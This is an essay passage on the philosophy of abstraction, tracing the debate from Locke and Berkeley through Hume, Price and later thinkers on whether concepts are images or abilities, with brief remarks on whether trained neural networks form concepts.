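# Abstraction as Image or as Ability, and Whether Trained Systems Form Concepts from Instances

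## The problem of abstract ideas when ideas are images

In the philosophy of mind, abstraction is the move from encountering particular things to thinking about kinds of things. A child meets several dogs and eventually can think about dogs in general. Philosophers have long disagreed about what she has gained. Some think it is an item in the mind, which the oldest version of this view takes to be something like a picture, and others think it is an ability. The standard example comes from geometry. Anyone who pictures a triangle pictures one with particular angles, such as one right angle or three equal angles. Yet the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles holds for every triangle, and a person who follows it while picturing only one learns something about all of them. If the thought was the picture, it is unclear how it came to be about more than the picture showed.

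An *instance* is a particular thing that falls under a concept, such as one dog. A *feature* is a property of an instance, or of a picture or description of it, that a mind or a machine can respond to, such as the dog's colour or the outline of its ears. A *category* is the set of all things a concept applies to, including those nobody has encountered. A *concept* is what a thinker has when it can think of things as being of a kind. This definition is deliberately minimal because what it takes to have a concept is in dispute. A *mental image* is an experience like perceiving something, but without that thing being present to the senses, as when someone pictures their kitchen table while away from home. A *disposition* is a standing readiness to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is fragile before anybody drops it, and a person can be ready to recognise a dog while thinking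 about something else.

The trouble with the triangle comes from three claims, each of them plausible alone:

- A general thought needs a general idea, meaning something in the mind that by its own nature stands for every member of a kind.
- Ideas are images.
- Every image is of something particular, with a particular shape and size.

People do have general thoughts, so the three claims cannot all be true. If ideas are images and images are always particular, no idea is general by nature, and nobody could think about triangles as such. *Imagism* is the view that the basic vehicles of thought are mental images. An imagist has to say either that some images are less than particular or that an image can serve general thought while remaining particular. Everyone else can deny that ideas are images, but must then explain what they are. The two classic texts are John Locke's *An Essay Concerning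 Humane Understanding* (1690) and George Berkeley's reply, *A treatise concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710).

### Locke's account

Locke starts from language. He observes that everything that exists is particular, yet most words are general. No one could remember a separate name for every leaf and every sheep, and such names would be useless anyway, since a speaker's private name for a thing means nothing to a hearer who has never met that thing. We therefore need general words. Locke holds that a word becomes general by being the sign of a general idea, and that an idea becomes general when the mind separates it from the circumstances of time and place, and from whatever else ties it to one individual. He calls this separation abstraction, and its product is an *abstract idea*, a single idea that stands for every member of a kind.

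His simplest example is a colour. The mind notices in chalk or snow today the same appearance it received from milk yesterday. It considers that appearance alone, apart from where it came from and what came with it, makes it represent all others of its kind, and names it "whiteness". The mind then sorts new things by whether they match this stored appearance.

According to Locke, a child at first has ideas only of individuals, such as her nurse and her mother, and these ideas are like pictures of them. Later she notices that many other things resemble those individuals in shape and other qualities, and she frames an idea in which they all share. She adds nothing new, but leaves out of her ideas of Peter and James, Mary and Jane, whatever is peculiar to each, and keeps what is common. She can form more general ideas in the same way. If she drops the human shape and keeps a body with life,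 sense and spontaneous motion, she has the idea of an animal. If she also drops sense and motion, she has the idea of a living thing. Leaving out still more gives her the ideas of body, substance, being and thing. Each more general idea is part of the less general ideas from which she formed it.

The passage that made the theory notorious comes much later in the *Essay*, where Locke argues that people do not know general truths first. He says that general ideas are hard to form, and that even the idea of a triangle takes some pains and skill. This idea must be neither oblique nor right-angled, neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". He adds that it is something imperfect that cannot exist, and that it combines parts of several inconsistent ideas.

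This does not fit well with the story about the child. Leaving out the differences between triangles would give an idea with *none* of the special shapes, and it is hard to see where the "all" comes from. Tillas (2014), in *How Do Ideas Become General in their Signification?*, charitably suggests that the idea has none of the three special shapes but can stand for triangles that have any of them. That removes the contradiction but, as Tillas points out, it does not help an imagist, because any image of a triangle must still show a particular kind of triangle.

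### What Locke may have meant

Locke's readers disagree about what abstraction does to the original idea. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, sum up the disagreement with two descriptions from the literature. Jonathan Dancy's slogan is that abstraction is subtraction, meaning that the mind builds a new idea with only some of the features of the old ones. J. L. Mackie describes abstraction as selective attention, in which the mind keeps the full idea of a snowball, including its size and roundness, but attends only to its colour.

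Locke's text gives some support to both readings, abstraction as subtraction and abstraction as selective attention. The child who leaves out what is peculiar to Peter and James is subtracting, while the mind that considers only the whiteness of the milk seems just to be attending. Locke also noticed a limit to subtraction. In his chapter on the names of simple ideas, he says that nothing can be left out of white and red to make them agree in one common appearance. Taking rationality away from the idea of a man may leave the idea of an animal, but taking redness away from red leaves nothing. Locke's solution is that the word "colour" covers these ideas only because they all enter the mind through the eyes, a fact about their origin that nobody could find by inspecting an image of red.

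There is also disagreement about whether Locke's ideas are images. Tillas takes them to be, and some of Locke's wording supports him. Locke describes the child's ideas of nurse and mother as like pictures, and he elsewhere supposes that a child's idea of a man is just like a painter's picture of the visible appearances. But in the same discussion he describes a person whose idea of man consists of body, language and reason and "leaves out the shape wholly", which could not be a picture. The child's most general ideas, those of substance, being and thing, could not be pictures either. And he spells out the general idea of man as a solid extended substance with life, sense, spontaneous motion and the faculty of reasoning, which is a list and not an image. Most likely he used the word "idea" for two things, and his more general ideas are closer to descriptions than to pictures. If so, he escapes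 the three claims by denying that all ideas are images.

The items on the list, such as life and sense, are themselves general, so something must still explain how the mind acquired them. Laurence and Margolis make this point with the example of a snowball. If the mind first represents it as cold, white and round, it already has a general representation of white, which is what abstraction was meant to produce. If the mind instead represents two snowballs only as "this" and "that", it has no basis for grouping them together. They conclude that some general representations are probably innate, as the best explanation rather than a proof.

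The child with the painter's picture raises another difficulty. Locke imagines her growing up in England, where everyone she has seen is pale. Pale skin has therefore become part of her idea of a man, and she can "demonstrate" that a black man is not a man. Locke uses the case to show that logical maxims prove nothing beyond what someone's ideas already contain, but it also shows a general problem with learning from instances. The child has correctly followed Locke's method by keeping what was common to all the people she met. The instances seen so far may share a feature that the whole category does not, and the method gives her no way to tell when this has happened.

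### Berkeley's attack

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley (1685—1753)* divides his case against abstract ideas into three points: we cannot in fact form them, we do not need them for communication or knowledge, and they are inconsistent and therefore inconceivable.

Berkeley supports the first point by reporting what he can and cannot imagine. He can picture a two-headed man, or a creature that is human above and horse below, and he can consider a hand or an eye apart from the rest of the body. But any hand he imagines has a particular shape and colour, and his idea of a man is always of a tall, short or middle-sized one. He concludes that the mind can separate in thought only what could exist separately in fact, as a hand could exist without its body. It therefore cannot form an idea of motion without a moving body, or of motion that is neither fast nor slow.

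Berkeley uses Locke's admission that abstract ideas are difficult to form as an argument against their usefulness. Adults are not aware of doing this work, he argues, so they must have done it as children. Yet he finds it hard to believe that two children cannot chatter about their sugar-plums and rattles until they have first "tacked together numberless inconsistencies". On the inconsistency itself, he quotes Locke's triangle passage and asks readers whether they can find any such idea in their own minds.

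The appeal to introspection is weak evidence about how the mind works. Laurence and Margolis note that Locke thought self-observation made it evident that general ideas come from abstraction, while Berkeley and Hume introspected and found nothing of the kind. They add that much of the mind can't be introspected. The remark about children counts against Locke's claim that abstraction takes "pains and skill", but not against a process that happens without effort or notice. The principle about separation is the strongest argument, but it depends on treating conceiving as imagining. A person can think about motion without deciding on a speed, whatever she imagines at the time.

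Even for images, the principle works better in some cases than in others. An outline drawing of a man has no skin colour, and perhaps a mental image can be sketchy in the same way. Berkeley's best example is the triangle, which he took from Locke. A triangle's sides fix its angles, so an image that shows the sides also determines whether the triangle is right-angled.

### A particular idea that stands for all of its sort

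Berkeley accepts general ideas but denies that there are *abstract* general ideas. He explains generality by use: an idea that is particular in itself becomes general when it is made to stand for all other particular ideas of the same sort. For example, a geometer showing how to cut a line in two draws a black line an inch long. The line has a particular length, but in the demonstration it represents all lines, so his proof holds for every line. On this view, universality is a relation between a sign and the things it signifies, and we should not expect to find it by examining the sign alone. Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* uses Christopher Gauker's labels for the contrast with Locke, calling Locke's account abstraction-as-subtraction and Berkeley's abstraction-as-representation.

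Berkeley raises an objection to his own view by asking how a proof about a right-angled isosceles triangle can establish anything about triangles with neither a right angle nor two equal sides. He answers that the diagram includes these particulars but the proof does not mention them. The usual proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles is an example. Call the corners A, B and C, and draw a line through A parallel to BC. The angle at B equals the angle between the new line and AB, because they are alternate angles. The angle at C equals the angle between the new line and AC for the same reason. These two angles and the angle at A together form a straight line, which is two right angles. No step depends on the size of any angle or the length of any side, so the same proof would work if the triangle had no right angle or equal sides.

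This account explains well why the proof is general, but it also shows how little of that generality is in the image. The same right-angled figure can be used to prove Pythagoras's theorem, that the square on the longest side equals the squares on the other two together. That result does not extend to all triangles, because its proof relies on the right angle. Since the picture may be identical in both proofs, the difference lies in the thinker's grasp, which is not another picture, of which features the reasoning used.

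The phrase "of the same sort" raises a similar question. A black line an inch long could stand for all lines, all black lines or all inch-long lines, and nothing visible in it shows which. Berkeley's remarks on definition give part of an answer. The word "triangle" has a fixed definition, a plane surface bounded by three straight lines, and he insists that keeping a word to one definition is different from making it stand everywhere for one idea. This fairly answers anyone who thinks each general word needs its own inner picture. But applying the definition requires understanding "surface", "three" and "straight", each of which is as general as "triangle". A defender of Locke can say that understanding the definition is what Locke meant by having the abstract idea.

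Berkeley moved some way towards this himself. In the 1734 edition he added a few sentences to his discussion of the proof, acknowledging that someone can consider a figure "merely as triangular" without attending to its particular angles or how its sides compare. "So far he may abstract," Berkeley writes, but he denies that this yields an abstract, general and inconsistent idea of a triangle. He adds that we can likewise consider Peter just as a man, or just as an animal, because we do not consider everything we perceive.

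Whether that concession gives Locke what he needed depends on what he meant by abstraction. If he meant selective attention, as Mackie holds, Berkeley has granted all of it and they disagree only about the word. If he meant subtraction, Berkeley has granted nothing, since he still denies that the mind has an idea stripped of particular details that it could store and compare things with. On either reading, the concession does not explain general thought. Triangularity is not a part of the figure, like one of its corners, that someone could attend to while ignoring the rest. Someone who attends to the shape of a right-angled triangle is attending to a right-angled shape. To consider it *merely as triangular* is to treat it as one would treat any other triangle, and a person who can do that already has the general thought that needed explaining. Brook (2012), in *Berkeley and Proof in Geometry*,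 argues on different grounds that attention cannot support the account of proof, because on Berkeley's own view of extension there are no Euclidean triangles to attend to.

Berkeley also allowed that people often use general words without having any idea in mind. He says that in reading and conversation people mostly use names as they use letters in algebra, where each letter marks a particular quantity but nobody needs to think of that quantity at every step. If that is right, people often think without a picture, relying instead on their readiness to use the word correctly and to bring suitable instances to mind when needed. David Hume, and later H. H. Price, put this readiness at the centre of their accounts.

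The same question now comes up about machines that learn from instances. An artificial neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable quantities, arranged in *layers*, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. To train a network to label photographs, engineers feed it a picture of a dog, compare its output with the right label, and adjust the quantities slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with a great many pictures and never supply a definition of a dog. The pattern of numbers that a given picture produces at some layer is the network's *internal representation* of it. A *language model* is a network trained in much the same way on text, to predict the next word or piece of a word. Buckner argues that one family of image-recognising networks performs a kind of abstraction that vindicates part of Locke's view. He claims only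 that these networks represent categories, and leaves aside concepts in the stricter sense that requires shared standards of correctness.

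## Concepts as abilities to recognise and to imagine

Berkeley held that a particular idea becomes general by standing for others of its sort, but he left it unclear what makes it stand for them. In *Of abstract ideas*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume called Berkeley's view one of the most valuable discoveries of recent years and added a psychological mechanism to explain this. He argued that an image of one dog can serve for thinking about dogs in general because the person who has it has also acquired a habit that makes her ready to imagine other dogs when they are relevant.

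Hume started from the problem that the idea of a man has to represent men of every height. It seems that it could do so only by showing every height at once or by showing no particular height. The first is too much for a finite mind, so most philosophers had settled for the second. Hume defended a weaker version of the first, in which the mind has every height available, well enough for ordinary purposes, without picturing them all at once.

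Hume also gave three arguments that an idea that specifies no particular height is impossible. First, the length of a line is not distinct from the line, so the mind cannot separate the two. Second, ideas are fainter copies of what he called impressions, such as sensory experiences, and every impression has definite degrees. Third, a triangle without definite proportions could not exist, so nobody can form a clear idea of one. Collier (2005), in *Hume and cognitive science*, answers each argument on Locke's behalf. The first assumes that ideas are images. To the second, Locke could reply that only particular ideas copy sensations, and that the mind constructs abstract ideas out of these. To the third, he could reply that an idea can leave out a triangle's proportions without being about a triangle that has none. Collier concludes that Hume showed how general thought could do without abstract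 ideas, but not that they are impossible.

### How a habit makes an image general

The habit forms and operates in a few steps, which the case of dogs can illustrate:

1. A person notices a resemblance among several things she often meets.
2. She applies one name, "dog", to all of them, whatever their differences.
3. Repeated use of the name creates a custom that links it to all these animals.
4. When she later hears the name, she imagines one dog with all its particulars, perhaps a brown spaniel lying down.
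5. She does not imagine the others, but the name has revived the custom, and she is ready to imagine any of them if her purpose requires it. Hume says that they are present "only in power".

The generality comes from the last step. Hume's example is a person who hears the word "triangle", pictures an equilateral one, and then considers the claim that the three angles of a triangle are equal to each other. The claim is true of her image, so with that image alone she would have no reason to reject it. But the other kinds of triangle, which she had overlooked, "immediately crowd in upon us", and she sees that the claim is false. Collier calls this mechanism a "counterexample machine", a phrase from the philosopher John Tienson. Hume said that with complicated ideas the right instance sometimes fails to appear, and that false reasoning often comes from this.

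The same mechanism helps to settle whether Berkeley's black line stands for all lines or only for black ones. According to Hume, a single image of an equilateral triangle an inch high can serve for talking about figures, regular figures, triangles or equilateral triangles, because each word comes with its own habit. If someone with this image in mind says that all figures have three sides, she will think of squares and circles, but if she says it of triangles, she won't. Her image is the same in both cases, but her thought is different because she is ready to think of different figures.

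A general word makes a person ready to recall certain particular ideas, which the Hume scholar Don Garrett named the word's *revival set*. Weintraub (2022), in *A Neglected Aspect of Hume’s Nominalism*, explains how Garrett uses the revival set to give Hume an account of simple judgements. The word "brown" stands for the idea of some brown thing, together with a readiness to recall ideas of other brown things. To believe that the dog Fido is brown is to have a lively idea of Fido in the revival set of "brown". If the idea is faint, the person is merely thinking of him as brown.

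Hume often writes as if the revival set contained only things the person has met. Weintraub argues that such a set would be too small. Suppose every house someone has seen had an even number of windows. If she could recall only those houses, she would never think of a house with an odd number and would conclude that all houses have an even number. People don't make this mistake, so the set must include houses they can imagine but have never seen. Locke's child, who inferred from the people she had met that all men are pale, likewise needed to imagine men unlike those she had met. Imagination therefore gives Hume an advantage over Locke's method of keeping whatever the known instances share. But to imagine a house with seven windows and count it as a house, a person must already treat the number of windows as irrelevant, and the imagined houses cannot explain why she does.

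Thinking of a single dog raises a similar problem. If "Fido" stood for one image, and the image was brown, nobody could think of Fido as black, because an image of a black dog would not be an image of Fido. Weintraub proposes, in Hume's spirit, that a proper name also has a revival set, which makes people ready to imagine Fido in the various ways he might have been.

### Telling a shape from a colour

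Someone who sees a globe of white marble sees its colour and shape together, and Hume thought that nobody could separate them even in imagination. Yet people do consider a globe's shape while ignoring its colour. Berkeley conceded that a person can consider a figure "merely as triangular", but he did not explain how. Hume imagined someone who sees the white globe, then a globe of black marble and a cube of white marble. The white globe resembles the black globe in one way and the white cube in another. With practice she learns to consider its shape by keeping in mind how it resembles the black globe, and its colour by keeping in mind how it resembles the cube. Her idea of the white globe is the same in both comparisons.

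This explanation does not treat whiteness or roundness as a part of the image that someone could look at alone. It also helps with Locke's difficulty that the mind can leave nothing out of white and red to make them agree. Hume points out in a footnote that simple ideas can be alike without sharing a component, as blue is more like green than like scarlet. But he then has to treat noticing resemblances as basic, because if a person needed the idea of shape to notice that the two globes are alike *in shape*, Hume would have explained nothing.

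### Price on recognition and thinking in absence

In *Thinking and Experience* (1953), H. H. Price (1899–1984), an Oxford philosopher and admirer of Hume, kept Hume's notion of readiness but did not tie it to images. C. D. Broad's *Critical Notes* (1954), a long review of the book, gives Price's two tests for whether someone has a general concept. She must be able to recognise instances as such when they are present to her senses, and to think of instances when none are present. Price called the second ability *thinking in absence*.

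Price regarded recognition as the basic intellectual act and did not think it required language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Habberley Price* explains, a parent can recognise her son without saying anything, even to herself. And anyone learning a language must be able to recognise its words, so recognition cannot depend on already having a language.

Price offered two descriptions of recognition, one in terms of shared properties and one in terms of resemblance, and thought both acceptable. In Broad's statement of the resemblance version, a person has met a number of cats that were strikingly alike in some respects and as different as possible in others. She recognises a new animal as a cat if it resembles each of those cats at least as closely as the least similar of them resembled one another. She does not have to recall them. They have left a lasting trace, which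 the new cat activates, and she usually just finds it familiar and reacts suitably. Price compared this to understanding the word "tall". Someone who calls a man tall is in a sense comparing him with people of various heights, but rarely has any of them in mind.

Price called recognition *primary* when the feature itself is present to the senses, as when someone sees that a thing is white. In *secondary* recognition a person goes further and sees, for example, that snow is cold, because she has found white and cold together before. Secondary recognition is a simple case of responding to a sign. Someone who hears a knock takes it that there is a person at the door, without needing a picture of a visitor or the word "visitor". In Price's view, her disposition to recognise a visitor has become partly active, and she may show this by listening for a voice or getting up.

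Animals respond to signs too, and Price often wrote about cats. A cat reacts much the same way to anything that looks enough like a mouse, whatever its exact size or colour. Its response therefore has some of the generality that Locke explained by abstract ideas, but we need not suppose that the cat has a mental picture of a mouse of no particular size.

### The case against imagism

According to Broad, Price insisted that most people have mental images, that visual images are quite like pictures, and that for some people words would be a poor substitute for them. But Price rejected imagism, along with the claim that words have meaning only as substitutes for images.

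Some imagists explained recognition by saying that a person carries a standard image in her mind, like a pocket ruler, and compares new things with it. Broad reports that Price easily showed that this is absurd. One obvious problem is that the comparison itself requires recognition, because she would have to recognise which of all the images she could form was the right one, and then recognise that the new thing matched it.

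Imagism looks more plausible as an account of thinking about absent things. An image of a dog, unlike the word "dog", resembles a dog. Price called such an image a "quasi-instance" of the concept, and he put models and diagrams in the same class. He suspected that imagists are puzzled that anyone can think of something absent, and that an image seems to make this less puzzling by making thinking more like looking. But a word can be about things without resembling them. People learn their first words by hearing them used in the presence of the things they stand for, which philosophers call *ostensive definition*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Price argued that someone who thinks about crocodiles in words is still using her memory of what a crocodile is like, because that memory is linked to her ability to produce and recognise the word. She does not need to picture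 one as well.

Even when people think in images, the image does not settle what they are thinking about. An image of a dog is also an image of a mammal and of an animal, and it may look too much like a particular fox terrier to be a good symbol for every dog. If the person wants to think about Fido, the image shows at best how Fido looked from one angle on one occasion, so individuals are no easier for an imagist than kinds. In Price's solution, which develops Hume's, the person's interests at the time, or a word that comes with the image, determine which resemblance matters. She may imagine several different dogs in turn, but usually she only feels ready to develop the image in some directions, perhaps into a spaniel, and to resist others, such as turning it into a cat. Broad remarks that this alone shows imagism to be incomplete, even as an account of thinking in images, because something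 other than the image helps determine what the person is thinking about.

Price was less strict than Hume about what images can be like. He thought some might be composites, like the portraits Francis Galton made by combining photographs of several faces. He even suggested that some images are indeterminate, which would make Locke partly right. Broad strongly doubted that Price had enough evidence for this, though he admitted he could not describe many of his own images without sounding absurd. Price's main argument does not depend on whether indeterminate images exist. An indeterminate image of a dog would still resemble both dogs and mammals, so something else would have to determine whether the thought was about dogs or mammals.

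### Concepts as dispositions

Even if concepts are not images, they might be objects of another kind that the mind inspects when it thinks. Price called this the classical theory. The objects might be universals (properties that many things share) or Locke's abstract ideas. Price rejected the theory mainly because he could not find himself inspecting any such object when he thought about dogs with no dog present. This argument is no stronger than Berkeley's appeal to introspection.

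His treatment of the evidence *for* the classical theory is more persuasive. People search for the right word and reject wrong ones before they have found it, so something other than the word must be guiding them. A listener can follow a long argument while conscious of only a few words at a time. The classical theory explains both facts by supposing that the whole thought is present to the mind in some other form. According to Broad, Price thought instead that several connected dispositions are partly active in such cases. On this view, the speaker feels ready to say some things and reject others, and has no further object to inspect.

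Price therefore held that a concept is a disposition that can show itself in many ways. The minimum is recognising an instance. When no instance is present, a person can show that she has the concept by responding to signs, forming images, drawing a diagram, building a model, talking intelligently or following what others say. The concept shows itself most fully when she is ready to put the same thought into different sentences. Since imagining is only one of these ways, someone who never pictures anything, as some people report, can still pass the test of thinking in absence by describing dogs accurately or buying dog food before the dog arrives.

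### Rules, simulations and skill with words

Immanuel Kant proposed a related account in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He agreed that no image of a triangle could be as general as the concept, and held that the concept rests instead on a *schema*, a rule by which the imagination produces images. With the concept of a dog, a person can trace the figure of a four-footed animal in general without limiting herself to any dog she has met. Similarly, five dots in a row are an image of five, but thinking of a thousand is more like having a method for representing that quantity. Hume had also thought that people rarely have an adequate idea of a thousand, but that they have the ability to produce one through the decimal system.

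Unlike a custom, a rule covers cases that nobody has met. It also determines which results are correct, whereas a custom only makes some results likely. The rule for triangles is easy to state, since it only requires enclosing a space with three straight lines. A rule for dogs is much harder to state, and Kant described the procedure as an art hidden in the depths of the human soul.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou offers a modern theory of this kind in *Abstraction in perceptual symbol systems*. He proposes that people develop a loose collection of *simulators* for properties and relations. A simulator is a body of stored experience that the brain can use to partly re-create what it is like to perceive something. Someone who sees or imagines a dog may apply the simulator for brown to its coat and the one for wet to its nose, and may use different simulators on another occasion. Barsalou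 concludes that memory contains no permanent or complete abstraction of a category. He thinks abstraction is the skill of constructing temporary interpretations of a category's members, although people fall into habitual ways of doing so. Like Hume, he explains generality by what a person can produce. But a simulator that can apply to any brown coat is already general, so his theory must also explain how people acquire simulators for properties.

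In *Mental Acts* (1957), Peter Geach made the ability less perceptual by treating concepts as capacities that people exercise in making judgements. A person who can use a word for something intelligently, in sentences she makes up herself, has the concept of that thing, though there may be other ways of having it. Anthony Kenny also treats concepts as abilities, and he distinguishes an ability both from its exercise and from its *vehicle*, the physical ingredient or structure that gives something the ability. Whisky can intoxicate because it contains alcohol, but its power to intoxicate is not a liquid. Similarly, a person's concept of a dog may depend on the state of her brain without being an item in it. A recent name for such views is *abilitism*.

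These theories differ in how much they rely on images. Hume relies on them most, since he says that people form the idea of an individual whenever they use a general term. Kant's rules are for making images but are not images themselves. Barsalou requires perceptual simulation, which in his wider theory does not have to be conscious. For Price, Geach and Kenny, images can help a person exercise a concept, but most concepts can be had without them.

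### What selects the right instances

All accounts that rely on recall need the right instance to come to mind at the right time. A person considering whether the angles of a triangle are always equal has to think of a scalene triangle, not a square or another equilateral triangle. Hume wrote that "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" collects the relevant ideas, and he admitted that no effort of human understanding can explain it. His theory risks being circular. If the faculty picks out the right ideas because it can already tell which ones are triangles, it presupposes the concept that the theory was supposed to explain.

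Hume replied that nobody can explain the ultimate causes of mental actions, and that pointing to similar cases is enough. For example, someone who has learned a poem by heart may be unable to recall it until she hears the first word, and then the rest comes back without her selecting anything. Resemblance among the instances should also make it easier for one to bring another to mind. Collier thinks ordinary association can explain this. People have heard one word together with many particular things, so the word comes to revive ideas of those things. Classification reverses the process, and a new object brings to mind the word for the group it most resembles. Psychologists have since built working models of recall from stored instances, so at least part of the process is not mysterious.

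Association explains why the word "triangle" brings triangles to mind, but it explains less well why the *relevant* triangle appears. Hume could have used his marble globe example to answer this. The claim that the angles are equal draws a person's attention to the angles, and she then compares triangles by their angles, as she compared the globes by their shape. Triangles with unequal angles would stand out. Hume can also reply that people often miss counterexamples, so the mechanism needs to succeed only as often as they do.

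A brown dog resembles a white dog, but it also resembles a brown shoe, and something must determine which likeness a learner responds to. According to Broad, both of Price's descriptions of recognition have to assume an innate tendency to be struck by certain likenesses when they stand out against a background of differences. This assumption avoids the circle, since a creature can respond in the same way to two things without thinking of them as belonging to a kind. It is also weaker than Laurence and Margolis's claim that some general representations are probably innate. But it means that experience alone does not explain the first general responses. A tendency to notice likenesses also does not explain how a learner comes to know that the number of windows is irrelevant to being a house.

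### "Not", "or" and "all"

A picture of an empty lawn does not show that there is no dog on it any more than it shows that there is no cat. No picture shows that either a dog or a cat knocked over the vase. Price considered this inability to picture "not" and "or" a "very serious defect" of imagism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

Hume held that believing something differs from merely thinking of it only in the liveliness of the idea. Thomas Reid, a contemporary critic, objected that this account has trouble with denial. Nguyen, in *Can Hume Deny Reid's Dilemma?*, discusses Reid's example of three people and the idea of life after death. One believes in it and has a lively idea, another has no opinion and has a faint idea, and the third firmly believes there is no such life. On Hume's account, the third person has the same belief as the first if his idea is lively, and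 no opinion if it is faint.

Lewis Powell has answered on Hume's behalf that to deny something is to have a lively idea of something else that excludes it. His example is a world completely full of chocolate pudding, with no room for Dumbo the elephant. People need not believe in the pudding to deny that Dumbo exists, because many other ideas would exclude him too. A general idea of Dumbo's non-existence could cover all of them, much as the idea of a dog covers many dogs. Nguyen objects that this is circular, because Powell's account requires the person to believe that the two ideas are incompatible, which means believing that they are *not* both true.

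A dispositional theorist might avoid this by saying that it could be enough if accepting one idea makes the person give up the other, even if she has no belief that they are incompatible. This would explain how people reject things, though not yet how they come to think about negation. In *Unperceived Existence and Hume's Theory of Ideas*, Cottrell also offers Hume an account of negation modelled partly on Hume's account of abstract ideas, but accepts that it does not apply to animals.

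Price, by contrast, looked for the beginnings of logic in animals. As Broad explains, a creature that has perceived a sign expects something to follow. While it waits, its state is one a person might express as "not yet", and if nothing happens, as "not after all". Being ready for several outcomes at once is something like "or". A cat watching a mouse is ready to do one thing if the mouse makes one move and another if it makes a different one, which is something like "if".

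Price traced the conditional to a conflict between tendencies. Suppose dark clouds and a sudden drop in the wind are each weak signs of rain but together are a strong one. A person who sees the clouds while the wind is still blowing thinks of the wind dropping. This thought partly arouses a strong expectation of rain, but the wind she still feels holds it back. Price took her state to correspond to the thought that *if* the wind drops, it will rain.

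These examples show that readiness can have something like a logical structure without words, which a single image cannot. But a cat that is ready for either of two moves may be unable to consider the thought "left or right", reject it, or use it in a longer thought. Geach argued that nobody could find anything in the sensible world to label "or" or "not", so people cannot learn these concepts by recognising instances. If these concepts are abilities, they are more plausibly abilities to reason. Part of understanding "or" is being able to accept that the dog or the cat broke the vase, learn that the dog was out, and conclude that the cat did it.

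Hume says more about "all", since his mechanism for recalling counterexamples is a check on claims about every member of a kind. But if no counterexample comes to mind, the claim may be true or the person may have failed to think of one. A proof, like the one about the angles of a triangle, gives the person a better reason to accept its conclusion, and a readiness to recall triangles could not replace it. Weintraub adds that there are infinitely many triangles while the mind, by Hume's own account, has a limited capacity, and that his theory of ideas generally has difficulty with sentences that contain connectives and quantifiers.

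### Concepts of things nobody can recognise

Price held that a genuine concept must be "cashable", meaning that anyone who has it could recognise an instance if they encountered one. Physicists plainly have the concept of an electron, though nobody can see or feel one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Price's requirement very implausible from a contemporary perspective.

He could try to answer by appealing to secondary recognition. People recognise a grey lump as lead by treating its visible features as signs, and a physicist might likewise treat a track in a detector as a sign of an electron. But Broad reports that, for Price, a sign must indicate something the person can recognise directly and has recognised directly in the past. Snow can look cold to someone only because she has felt the cold. Electrons clearly fail this condition, and Broad objected that even lead fails it,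 because being lead involves causal and dispositional properties, which nobody can recognise directly by looking at a lump.

Another possible reply is that people build the concept of an electron out of simpler concepts they can cash. This fits Price's broader empiricism, which holds that all ideas ultimately depend on things people have been acquainted with. For instance, a person can follow the instructions for a blood test and work out what a result means from things she can see. But the physicist's ability would then consist largely in combining concepts and reasoning with them, and much less in recognising instances.

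Geach's and Kenny's accounts allow someone to have a concept without being able to recognise its instances. A physicist has the concept of an electron because she can use the word in explanations, work out what an electron would do in a magnetic field, and correct someone who misuses the word. Recognising dogs is still good evidence that someone has the concept of a dog. Hume had already noticed that people can reason about government, church, negotiation and conquest without spelling out the simple ideas that make them up. If someone said that in war the weaker side always resorts to conquest instead of negotiation, listeners would notice the absurdity at once, and Hume thought the custom attached to the words was enough to explain this. But a student who has memorised a few sentences about electrons has also acquired habits with the word, including dispositions to make mistakes, so an ability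 theory must say which habits amount to having the concept.

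## What a concept requires beyond reliable sorting

The problem of the student who has only memorised sentences about electrons also arises in simpler cases. A thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room falls below 18 degrees. A well-trained parrot says "red" whenever it sees something red. A child who has the concept of red does the same. All three respond reliably, and the parrot may make fewer mistakes than the child. But hardly anyone thinks the thermostat has a concept of cold, and most people would hesitate to say the parrot has the concept of red.

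Price's two tests, recognising instances and thinking of them in their absence, explain part of the difference. The child can ask for her red cup when it is in another room. But a trainer could teach the parrot to say "red" at the sound of a bell, with nothing red in sight, and this would not seem to bring it closer to the concept. To explain what the parrot lacks, philosophers have looked to the child's ability to correct herself, to combine red with other things she can think about, and to draw conclusions. They have also looked outside her, to her connections with red things and other speakers.

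### Correcting one's own mistakes

Suppose the child calls a cup red under a coloured lamp, then carries it to the window and says it is orange after all. In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), the philosopher Colin Allen made this kind of self-correction central to attributing concepts to animals. He proposed that we can reasonably credit an animal with a concept of a kind of thing if it systematically tells some members of the kind from some non-members, can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and learns to do better as a result. An animal that can recognise its mistakes seems to have a grasp of the kind that goes beyond how the thing first looked.

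Self-correction is hard to identify from outside. If the parrot says "red" under the lamp and "orange" at the window, it may only have responded to two different appearances. A thermostat with a second sensor that overrides the first whenever they disagree would still have no concept of cold. To count as correcting herself, the child must treat her first answer as wrong, for instance by also taking back what she concluded from it. Training reduces a neural network's errors, but this fits Allen's description only if the network can also detect some of them without the labels people supplied.

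Self-correction may also develop later than the concept. A young child might know what red is before she can check her own judgements. Allen can accept this because he offered his conditions as good grounds for attributing a concept, not as a definition of having one.

### Combining one thought with another

Gareth Evans's *generality constraint*, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), requires that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, a child who can think that the cup is red and that the ball is blue can also think that the cup is blue and that the ball is red. Evans argued that thinking that the cup is red uses two abilities, one for thinking about the cup and one for thinking of things as red. If these abilities are separate, the child can combine each of them with others. If she could think of red only in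 connection with this cup, we would have no reason to say that she was thinking of *red*, since she might have just a single response to the red cup.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument about language in 1988. As *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) explains, they observed that almost everyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this *systematicity* and concluded that mental representations have parts that contribute roughly the same meaning wherever they occur. But a system could handle new combinations correctly without having such parts, so its behaviour could be systematic even if its representations were not. Evans's constraint is about what a thinker can think, and doesn't specify the internal arrangement that makes this possible.

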